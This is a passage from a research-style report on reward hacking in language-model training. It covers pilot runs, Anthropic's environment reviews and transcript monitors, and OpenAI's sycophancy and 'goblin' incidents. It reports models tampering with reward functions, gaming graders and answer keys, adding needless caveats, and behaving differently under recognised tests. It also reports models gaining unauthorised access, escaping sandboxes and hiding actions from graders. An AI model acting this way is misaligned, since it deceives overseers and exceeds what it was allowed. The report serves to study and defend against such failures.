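"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7 percent of stories at step 100 and was still becoming more common. The three lowest starting rates match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so they are probably rough estimates. Even so, a rare exploit can follow the same path as a common one after a longer delay, and a short pilot may end before the exploit starts to become more common.

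The difficulty of the intended task also mattered. In other runs, the model had to write short texts that met a list of requirements, and a hidden reward favored the word "silver". When the visible reward required meeting every requirement, which the model almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half the answers after 38 steps. With a single easy requirement, this took 47 steps. When the model could steadily improve by meeting more requirements, it took 58 or 77 steps, depending on the number of requirements. A task that is too hard or too easy leaves the model with little to learn except the exploit. A pilot should therefore use tasks that are about as hard for the pilot model as the full run's tasks will be for the full-sized model.

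Prime Intellect also tried to block the exploit by requiring that no word contain the letter v. This made matters worse, because it limited how well the model could do on the real task and left the hidden reward for "silver" in place. A team that repairs a reward should therefore run the pilot again.

Egashira and colleagues used a measure called conditional advantage to explain why some rare exploits spread and others don't. They took all the answers that contained a certain phrase and averaged the advantage that a perfect grader would have given each one. Rewarding a common phrase usually made training collapse if this average was negative, while performance usually just stopped improving if it was positive. They estimated the averages from 10,240 answers by the untrained model, so a team with a reliable grader for a sample of answers could do the same before a pilot.

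Researchers have also looked for warning signs that appear before an exploit becomes common. In its follow-up study, EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of rare exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that tended to lead to them, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. The early estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low. Their upward trend still identified the exploits that later became common, but the test was easy because it mostly involved distinguishing between a model trained on exploits and models that weren't.

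In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used measurements of a model's internal activity to forecast later hacking while the visible rate of hacking was still low. Zhang recounts that in one of their experiments, switching to a correct reward reduced hacking to 3 percent but didn't remove the underlying ability. That is a reason to start the full run from the original model rather than from one that learned an exploit in the pilot.

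### Which model to use

A pilot model can be too weak to learn an exploit. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat experiments, Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing from training with a faulty grader. After more preparatory training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, training with the same grader reduced its final score by 0.087. In Rajan's attacks on code tests, a stronger attacker also found more exploits in the same tests.

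Models of similar ability can also differ. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained two Qwen 3 models on them by reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned to use them very slowly, if at all. The researchers then switched to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. They trained models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13:

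| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

A team that used Qwen 3 as its pilot model might conclude that an environment was safe, then see a full-sized model from another family exploit it. Yet Qwen3-4B readily learned to replace the tests in Wong and colleagues' environment, probably because one trick worked on every LeetCode problem and the model didn't have to apply what it had learned to new kinds of exploit. When a pilot shows no hacking, the team can also ask the pilot model to look for exploits, as EleutherAI did.

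Even the right model may behave differently from one run to the next. Wong and colleagues tested several ways to suppress hacking, with three runs of each. Most runs ended either with no hacking or with hacking in 40 to 60 percent of answers, and both outcomes sometimes occurred under the same settings. If an exploit appears in a third of runs, it will be absent from a single pilot two times in three, and from all of three pilots about 30 percent of the time.

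Some effects also grow over a long run. OpenAI studied saved versions of its o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught one copy of each version that graders preferred a certain coding style and developers preferred the opposite, and taught another copy the reverse. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones. A short pilot would show only the start of such a trend. Some problems appear only at full scale, and Anthropic once had to roll back a run at that scale.

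### A leaky grader that did little harm

Pilots can also raise false alarms, because a gap between the reward and the independent measure doesn't always mean that training is doing harm. For example, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, five times with a few original tests and five times with a much larger set. Zhang chose the main comparison and the standard for judging it before collecting the data.

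The original tests gave out 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 problems held back from training. The data were compatible with a loss of up to 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within that limit. But a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of the gain from training, which improved the main model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the two sets of test problems.

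The models apparently didn't learn to exploit the tests. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and these accounted for no larger share of the rewarded answers even when Zhang doubled the number of training steps. In the LeetCode environment, however, the exploit went from appearing in almost no answers to appearing in most. A gap that widens during a pilot is therefore a more serious warning than one that stays constant.

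Some damage could still be missing from the average. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger set of tests, so training in those groups reinforced only programs that were probably wrong. On held-out problems with leaky tests, the models trained with the original tests ended 1.6 points behind, but Zhang found this gap only after looking at the data, and it didn't clearly recur in the other models.

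### Audits during the full run

A team can keep checking a sample of accepted answers after the full run begins. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers to check first. They started with the groups that had the fewest passes, because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly.

They tested this on a model from the LeetCode environment that was already using the exploit in 24 percent of rollouts. When they could check up to a third of the accepted answers, their method reduced hacking to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking accepted answers at random left the rate at 46 to 56 percent and used about twice as many checks. Both methods gave a detected exploit a lower reward than an ordinary failure. Without that extra penalty, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes worked no better than choosing groups at random.

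## How frontier labs review training environments

A pilot run can test a few rewards closely, but a large lab trains each model on a mix of environments that many teams and suppliers keep adding to. The lab needs a routine for deciding which environments to use in a run and for noticing any faulty ones that get in. Anthropic has described its routine in detail, including several failures.

### From a handful of classifiers to a review of everything

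Anthropic's tools for reviewing training environments date from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack rewards, and the company didn't detect this until late in training. The first tools were a few classifiers, models that label whether text shows a particular behaviour. They grew into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude 4, the next model family, was the first that Anthropic assessed for misalignment (behaviour its developers would object to) during training.

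The review before training looks for possible reward hacks and for prompts that ask for something other than what the grader rewards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that this review found numerous problems in the training environments for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic fixed those problems, but the review missed others, and the model trained on them. Anthropic had not measured how effective the review was, so the problems it found could have been most of the total or a small part of it.

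A separate review covers whether an environment could teach a model to seek power. The criteria are whether the task rewards pursuing goals that extend far into the real world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well on the task. No environment rated highly on these criteria, and people who read the highest-rated ones found nothing concerning.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this a good check but points out that it assumes the model will do the task as intended. Suppose the task is to book a flight on a simulated website. A reviewer would see no reason for the model to seek power. But if the booking page is broken and the grader accepts any completed booking, the model might pass by guessing the password to a colleague's account, and training would reinforce that.

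### Reading transcripts during the run

Anthropic also monitors what a model does during training. For Mythos Preview, the company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the run, according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

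The model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of rollouts and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. At that rate, someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success, while a sample of 300,000 would contain about 30 successes.

In about 0.2 percent of rollouts, the model gained access it wasn't supposed to have. For example, it reached a command line from an environment meant to allow only clicking and typing in windows, or recovered information deliberately hidden from it. Telling the model not to do such things didn't always work. Anthropic cites the behaviour it saw in training as evidence that the earlier review had let problematic environments through.

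To find out how much the monitoring misses, Anthropic ran one key component of it on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90 percent of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue if they had appeared in training. It did not reliably detect these:

- The model tried to use a tool in a way the tool didn't support. The monitor classed this as wasted effort, although it would have been a hack if it had worked.
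- The model completed only the part of the task that the grader would check, or looked for tasks that offered free points.
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.
- The model used a hack that its instructions described as acceptable. Anthropic sometimes gives such permission on purpose, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that a model that learns a hack is less likely to learn to misbehave elsewhere.

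The component was also less reliable at detecting disguised hacks.

Anthropic knew what the monitor should find and counted what it missed, which is the sort of test that practitioners' accounts lack. But the 90 percent figure applies to one part of the monitoring during training, not to the review beforehand, and it covers only hacks that somebody had already recognised. Breaking through a network restriction looks suspicious on almost any task, but doing only the graded part of a task, or bluffing, can look like ordinary work in a transcript. To spot either of these, a monitor needs information about what the task was supposed to require.

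When the monitoring finds a reward hack, Anthropic tries to repair the grader or the environment. Engineers build a small separate test that recreates the problem and use it to develop the repair. Anthropic does not use the monitor's verdicts as a reward, because the model could then learn to satisfy the monitor without otherwise behaving better.

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to some environments it added after employees had begun using early versions of Mythos Preview. These penalised the model for actions like raising its own access rights or taking destructive shortcuts. They gave no reward for finishing the task, since such a reward might have encouraged the model to do the same things less visibly.

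### Three days of training undone

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because of two behaviours. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, because it had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did. It also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats to its answers.

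The grader rewarded disclaimers, an incidental trait of good answers. Comparing pairs of answers that differed only in needless caveats might have exposed this before training. The notes to the reviewer would have been harder to predict, because they appeared in environments that may have had nothing wrong with them. Reviewing environments one at a time can't show what a model will carry over from one to the others.

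Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that predated both behaviours, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't relearn them. Fixing the environments and continuing from the latest version of the model would have saved three days, but experiments on smaller models suggest that a behaviour, or at least the ability behind it, can remain after training switches to a correct reward.

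Anthropic later restarted part of another model's training because of faulty data. According to passages thezvi quotes from its August 2026 risk report, a set of examples meant to teach the model to admit bad behaviour also taught the bad behaviour itself because of a bug. At that stage the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview to go along with harmful text already written into its answers. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still went back to a point before the faulty data to train the model that became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The fault was in examples for the model to imitate, so checking a reward function would not have found it.

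### The month-long freeze

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide how to handle each environment the automated review flagged, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were accumulating faster than staff could deal with them. The company had also discovered that, because of several misconfigurations, some of its reward code could accidentally read the model's chain of thought. It found other problems in code that had grown messy.

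In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it made four changes:

- It rebuilt the software that runs the environments.
- It introduced a specification that every reward and environment has to follow, with safeguards against exposing the chain of thought to graders.
- It asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it.
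- It rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to be certified again before entering another training run.

A shared specification can prevent some faults in every environment that uses it. Engineers can build a safeguard into one approved format for passing a model's answer to a grader, so reviewers don't have to check each team's own code for the same mistake. But the specification can't ensure that the tests for a particular task reject wrong answers, so each environment still needs its own review.

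During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It put them back only after repairing them. These environments were already in use and had presumably been through the older review, so the figure gives some idea of how much that review missed.

Anthropic's figure is hard to compare with the audits of public benchmarks, which mostly counted individual tasks. One environment can contain many tasks, and the figure doesn't separate environments with a single bad task from those that are faulty throughout. It also combines flaws that teach a model to cheat with flaws that only waste computing power.

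### Alarms that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alarm. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the alarms more precise.

Both measures make sense, because reviewers who see frequent false alarms have reason to expect the next one to be false too. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with a fifth of the sound ones. The reviewers receive 270 alarms, of which 180 are false. If they correctly dismiss all 180 but also dismiss a fifth of the true alarms, 18 more flawed environments stay in training. The total is then 28, nearly three times the 10 that the monitor missed. A lab should therefore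 measure the accuracy of the monitor and the reviewers together.

Some flawed environments go undetected, at least for a time. When Anthropic looked back through the training of Mythos 5, it found computer-use tasks whose intended solution wasn't available. The model tried to complete them anyway by fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords or getting around logins, with the justification that the website was only a simulation. Such rollouts made up about 0.025 percent of the training. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments, mostly because its regular monitoring caught them.

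The same investigation found that in about 2 to 3 percent of rollouts, the model recognised a constraint but argued its way around it. In 42 percent of these cases, it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it had been told to do. In another 16 percent, it guessed what was in the answer key. For example, it worked out that an answer was 7 but submitted 6 because it expected the key to have 6. Such a guess earns reward whenever the key contains the expected mistake, so a wrong answer key can teach a model to give answers it has reason to think are false.

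Anthropic paused some environments again in the summer of 2026, after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The pause covered higher-risk training environments and lasted several weeks, and the company also added a classifier to detect escape attempts. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

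### Training on the environments that a review would remove

Anthropic suspects that its reviews prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws the reviews missed contributed to the incidents that happened. To test part of this idea, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that a model had hacked in an earlier training run or that reviewers had found a model could hack.

The researchers then put the model in simulations where another language model made up the result of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The hack-trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (the isolated computer it was supposed to stay in) and attacked other simulated systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the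 cybersecurity simulations.

One simulation copied parts of a real attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hack-trained model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs (uncertainty range about 26 to 52 percent), while eight production models never did.

According to thezvi, the model still looked fairly well aligned when nothing in the situation suggested a reward or a grader. It also hacked impossible coding tasks less often when researchers told it they were testing for reward hacking, often reasoning that the test called for not hacking. The training seems to have taught it to look for whatever would score well, which could make it appear safe in a test it recognised.

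This is good evidence that hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but the experiment used a higher proportion of them than an ordinary run would. An ordinary run mixes flawed environments with sound ones and with others designed to improve the model's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few remaining flaws would do.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing certain reward hacks, then trained it only on coding environments where those hacks worked. The environments came from Sonnet 3.7's real training. Sonnet 3.7 had not discovered these hacks, but it could have. Models that learned the hacks went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production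 RL*.

Attempts to reproduce this elsewhere have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect with programming-contest problems and three kinds of hack. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to hack in a wider variety of environments without becoming severely misaligned. These environments were probably less realistic than Anthropic's, which might explain the difference, as might the choice of model or the lack of preparatory documents.

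*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in which learned exploits spread to other tasks in limited ways, and a second model could pick them up by imitating the first. Ordinary performance measures often did not reveal the problem, which is a reason to inspect environments as well as test scores.

### Repairing flaws is only part of the job

Finding every faulty grader might not solve the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* leaves open how much of it would remain if a lab perfected the incentives in all its existing environments. Some kinds of task may reward a model for appearing to succeed, however the grader is designed. For example, if a long strategy document is hard to check, a persuasive bad one may score as well as a good one.

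Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows that leaving out useful environments can also do harm. The company had prepared a few environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned reward only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them but with a new penalty for unnecessary questions.

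Employees found the version without the environments much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between ordinary runs. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, though it now considers removing them a mistake.

In later simulations of a security exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it with a wider set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, this model averaged about 2.8 for reasoning its way to a convenient conclusion, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This comparison is more informative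 than the one between different models because both versions started from the same partly trained model, but it used only 12 scenarios, with another model as the judge.

Newer models seem to cheat less. In simulated tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Anthropic believes that removing exploitable environments helped its models, but it hasn't confirmed the cause. It also expanded its alignment training over the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to the reviews alone.

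### Checks and incidents at other developers

Other developers have described specific checks, such as Meta's tests of the Gaia2 grader, OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks and Google Cloud's advice for AlphaEvolve. These accounts cover individual graders and benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's figures for a whole production mix.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects examples from several companies. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. During training at OpenAI, one model planned to report success whenever its input was empty, and another planned to read the value it needed from the test. Blocking one route is therefore a weak fix if the grader still rewards the result.

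The OpenAI examples come from the models' chains of thought, which can provide useful warnings. But OpenAI cautions against using statements in them to measure how strongly a model pursues reward. Models from several companies have reasoned explicitly during training about what a grader would reward, without special prompting. However, a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

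Anthropic found a few cases of this in Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal activity. In one training rollout, the model was considering how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions, but its written reasoning didn't mention this. A monitor that only searches the text for mentions of graders would miss such a case.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Nearly all the figures on Anthropic's reviews come from Anthropic, which decides what to publish and has an interest in concluding that its investment in safety worked. The public version of its April report omits part of the discussion of environment review to protect intellectual property. The company's admissions are more credible than its reassurances, since a company gains little by inventing a failure to notice flawed environments. However, readers can't tell whether the failures it has disclosed are typical.

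Outside evaluators have had growing access, though mostly for purposes other than reviewing training environments. When the nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later assessment by METR staff, relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

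When that assessment appeared in October, Anthropic had already agreed to give METR much wider access for a separate investigation into the break-ins at real systems. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Such an investigation could trace a particular incident back to flawed environments. To measure how well the review itself works, outsiders would instead have to plant faults in a sample of environments, or inspect a random sample that has already passed, and count what Anthropic's reviewers missed.

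## Rewards that favoured the wrong style in ChatGPT

OpenAI has described two cases in which faulty rewards affected the ChatGPT models people were using. In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o, then the default model, to flatter users. From November 2025, newer models mentioned goblins more and more often. In both cases, the rewards favoured an incidental trait of good answers.

### The update that flattered users

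OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by testing many small changes to training separately, then combining the promising ones. The April 2025 changes involved fresher data, the chatbot's memory and user feedback, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

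For example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals score the flattering answer higher by 0.15 and 0.12. If only one new signal is added, the frank answer still scores higher overall, by 0.05 or 0.08. If both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.07 higher. A team therefore has to test the total reward with its final weights as well as each signal.

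Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They put more of the blame on OpenAI giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blamed a focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, results from tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

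Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI reports that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch but had not measured it.

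The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the rollout began.

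However, the previous version, from late March, was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
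- It would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These measures all check a finished model. OpenAI also planned to change how it used feedback, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Why users' approval was a poor check

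The A/B test and the new reward both measured what users liked, so the test was not an independent check on the reward. This is dangerous because users can prefer advice that affects them badly. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 people in which validating advice made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants nevertheless preferred and trusted the assistants that gave this advice.

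Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem too. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest why thumbs-up data may be especially risky. People with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that confirms it, so the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The buttons in ChatGPT collect this kind of rating. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

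They did prove a result that a team can use before training. For light training, the change in how often a trait appears is approximately:

change in frequency ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, and β is the strength of training. If 20 percent of the answers flatter the user, β is 1, and flattering answers earn 0.1 more reward on average, their share rises by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, to 21.6 percent. Under heavier training, average rewards can be a poor guide because a few flattering answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

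Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n sampling to another model's answers. As n grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

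Running this comparison on the combined reward would have been the check most likely to expose the GPT-4o fault before training. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from other reward models and mostly from selecting answers rather than training on them. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't report such a comparison.

Replacing users' ratings with an LLM judge's might not have helped. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral answers with sycophantic versions of them. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Those people were reading replies to somebody else's opinion, which may be why flattery didn't sway them.

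### Where the goblins came from

The second fault took much longer to trace. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company didn't find this especially alarming.

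GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026 and mentioned the creatures even more. Gizmodo reported that some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". These figures imply that "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in other ChatGPT responses.

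The instructions for Nerdy told the model to be playful with language, which explained part of this. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers from reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so the figure shows how consistent the preference was but not how strong.

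### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. For example, if mentions had risen from 1 to 5 percent of answers with the instructions, they might have risen from 0.01 to 0.05 percent of answers without them. The same weights produce the answers in both cases, so a change that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other.

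Such transfer doesn't always happen. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that scored low on narcissism and two related traits in normal use, but near the top of the scale when its instructions included an invented word. A team therefore has to measure a trained behaviour with and without the instructions that go with it.

Reusing the model's answers can spread a habit further. OpenAI describes this loop:

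1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers mention goblins.
3. Training makes goblins more common in the model's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model mentions goblins more readily, so later rollouts can contain even more of them.

After the fourth step, removing the reward no longer removes the habit, because the model learns it from the examples themselves. GPT-5.5 picked up the habit this way. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause, and many of its fine-tuning examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The company also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

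OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. As a stopgap, it also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence, but the company doesn't report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. It therefore can't say how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused examples.

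A controlled experiment shows that a small amount of tainted data can be enough to make a reward model favour a particular word. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained reward models on pairs of answers labelled by preference. In some pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word "AI". When these pairs made up 5 percent of the data, selecting answers with the resulting reward model increased the word's frequency about as much as selecting them with a model trained on the original, heavily tainted dataset.

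OpenAI discovered the connection to Nerdy about four months after it first counted mentions of goblins. It would probably have found the connection much sooner by comparing rewards in November, because it already knew which words to look for and the same comparison later exposed the fault. Doing so might also have kept many of the examples out of GPT-5.5's training data.

### Running the comparison before training

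A team can make the same comparison without waiting for a training run. Suppose it has written a reward for a playful personality and wants to know whether the reward favours creature metaphors. It samples answers to five tasks from the starting model, sorts them by whether they contain such a metaphor, and averages the rewards:

| Task | With a creature | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
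| Explain computer memory | 0.82 | 0.71 | +0.11 |
| Fix a short program | 0.74 | 0.68 | +0.06 |
| Summarise a lease | 0.55 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Compare two phones | 0.77 | 0.69 | +0.08 |
| Plan a week of meals | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

The creature answers score higher on four of the five tasks, by 0.064 on average over all five. This is only weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased reward would favour them on at least four of five tasks about 19 percent of the time. If the team tries 50 tasks and the creature answers score higher on 40, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because an unbiased reward would favour them on at least that many less than 1 time in 10,000.

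The difference is small next to rewards of 0.7 or 0.8, but GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the standard deviation is 0.16, a difference of 0.064 gives creature answers an advantage 0.4 higher on average.

Sorting has two weaknesses. If only one answer in 1,000 mentions a creature, the team needs about 10,000 answers to find ten examples. The creature answers may also be better in other ways, for instance because the model writes metaphors when it understands a topic well.

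The alternative is to have a language model rewrite an answer to add the trait. The model can add a mention of a goblin to any answer, even if such mentions are rare. But it may also change the answer's length or polish, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had each answer rewritten twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions because both reflected the model's habits.

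The researchers also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per trait, because a reward may favour a trait that people want. The reward models' choices differed from the majority human judgement on only 15 percent of the pairs that tested for lists, but on more than half of those that tested for jargon or vagueness. A team that penalised every trait its reward favoured would discourage some useful lists.

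Hahm and colleagues' main experiment shows that rewritten pairs can give false reassurance. They trained a model to respond to certain prompts with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.

When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79.4 percent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9 percent of 1,000 such pairs. Answers with the word received an average reward of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for those without it. Checking the people or models that supply the labels can therefore miss faults in the reward model, which needs its own check.

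The researchers also tried four public reward models, and all four scored the version without "AI" higher in the rewritten pairs. Best-of-n sampling with these reward models still made "AI" more common, because the model's better answers contained it. Testing with rewritten pairs would therefore have cleared all four reward models, whereas sorting the model's own answers would have revealed the problem. The researchers had deliberately given this model its habit, but in CHERRL, biases planted in the judge also tended to spread sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in successful answers.

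A team should therefore use both methods. If the reward favours the trait in rewritten pairs as well as in the model's own answers, the reward needs fixing. If it favours the trait only in the model's own answers, the model's better answers tend to have the trait, and the team could add good examples that lack it.

### Traits that nobody has thought of

Reviewers must choose a trait to test before they can make any of these comparisons. Sycophancy was an obvious choice in 2025, but few reviewers would have thought to check whether a personality reward favoured mentions of goblins.

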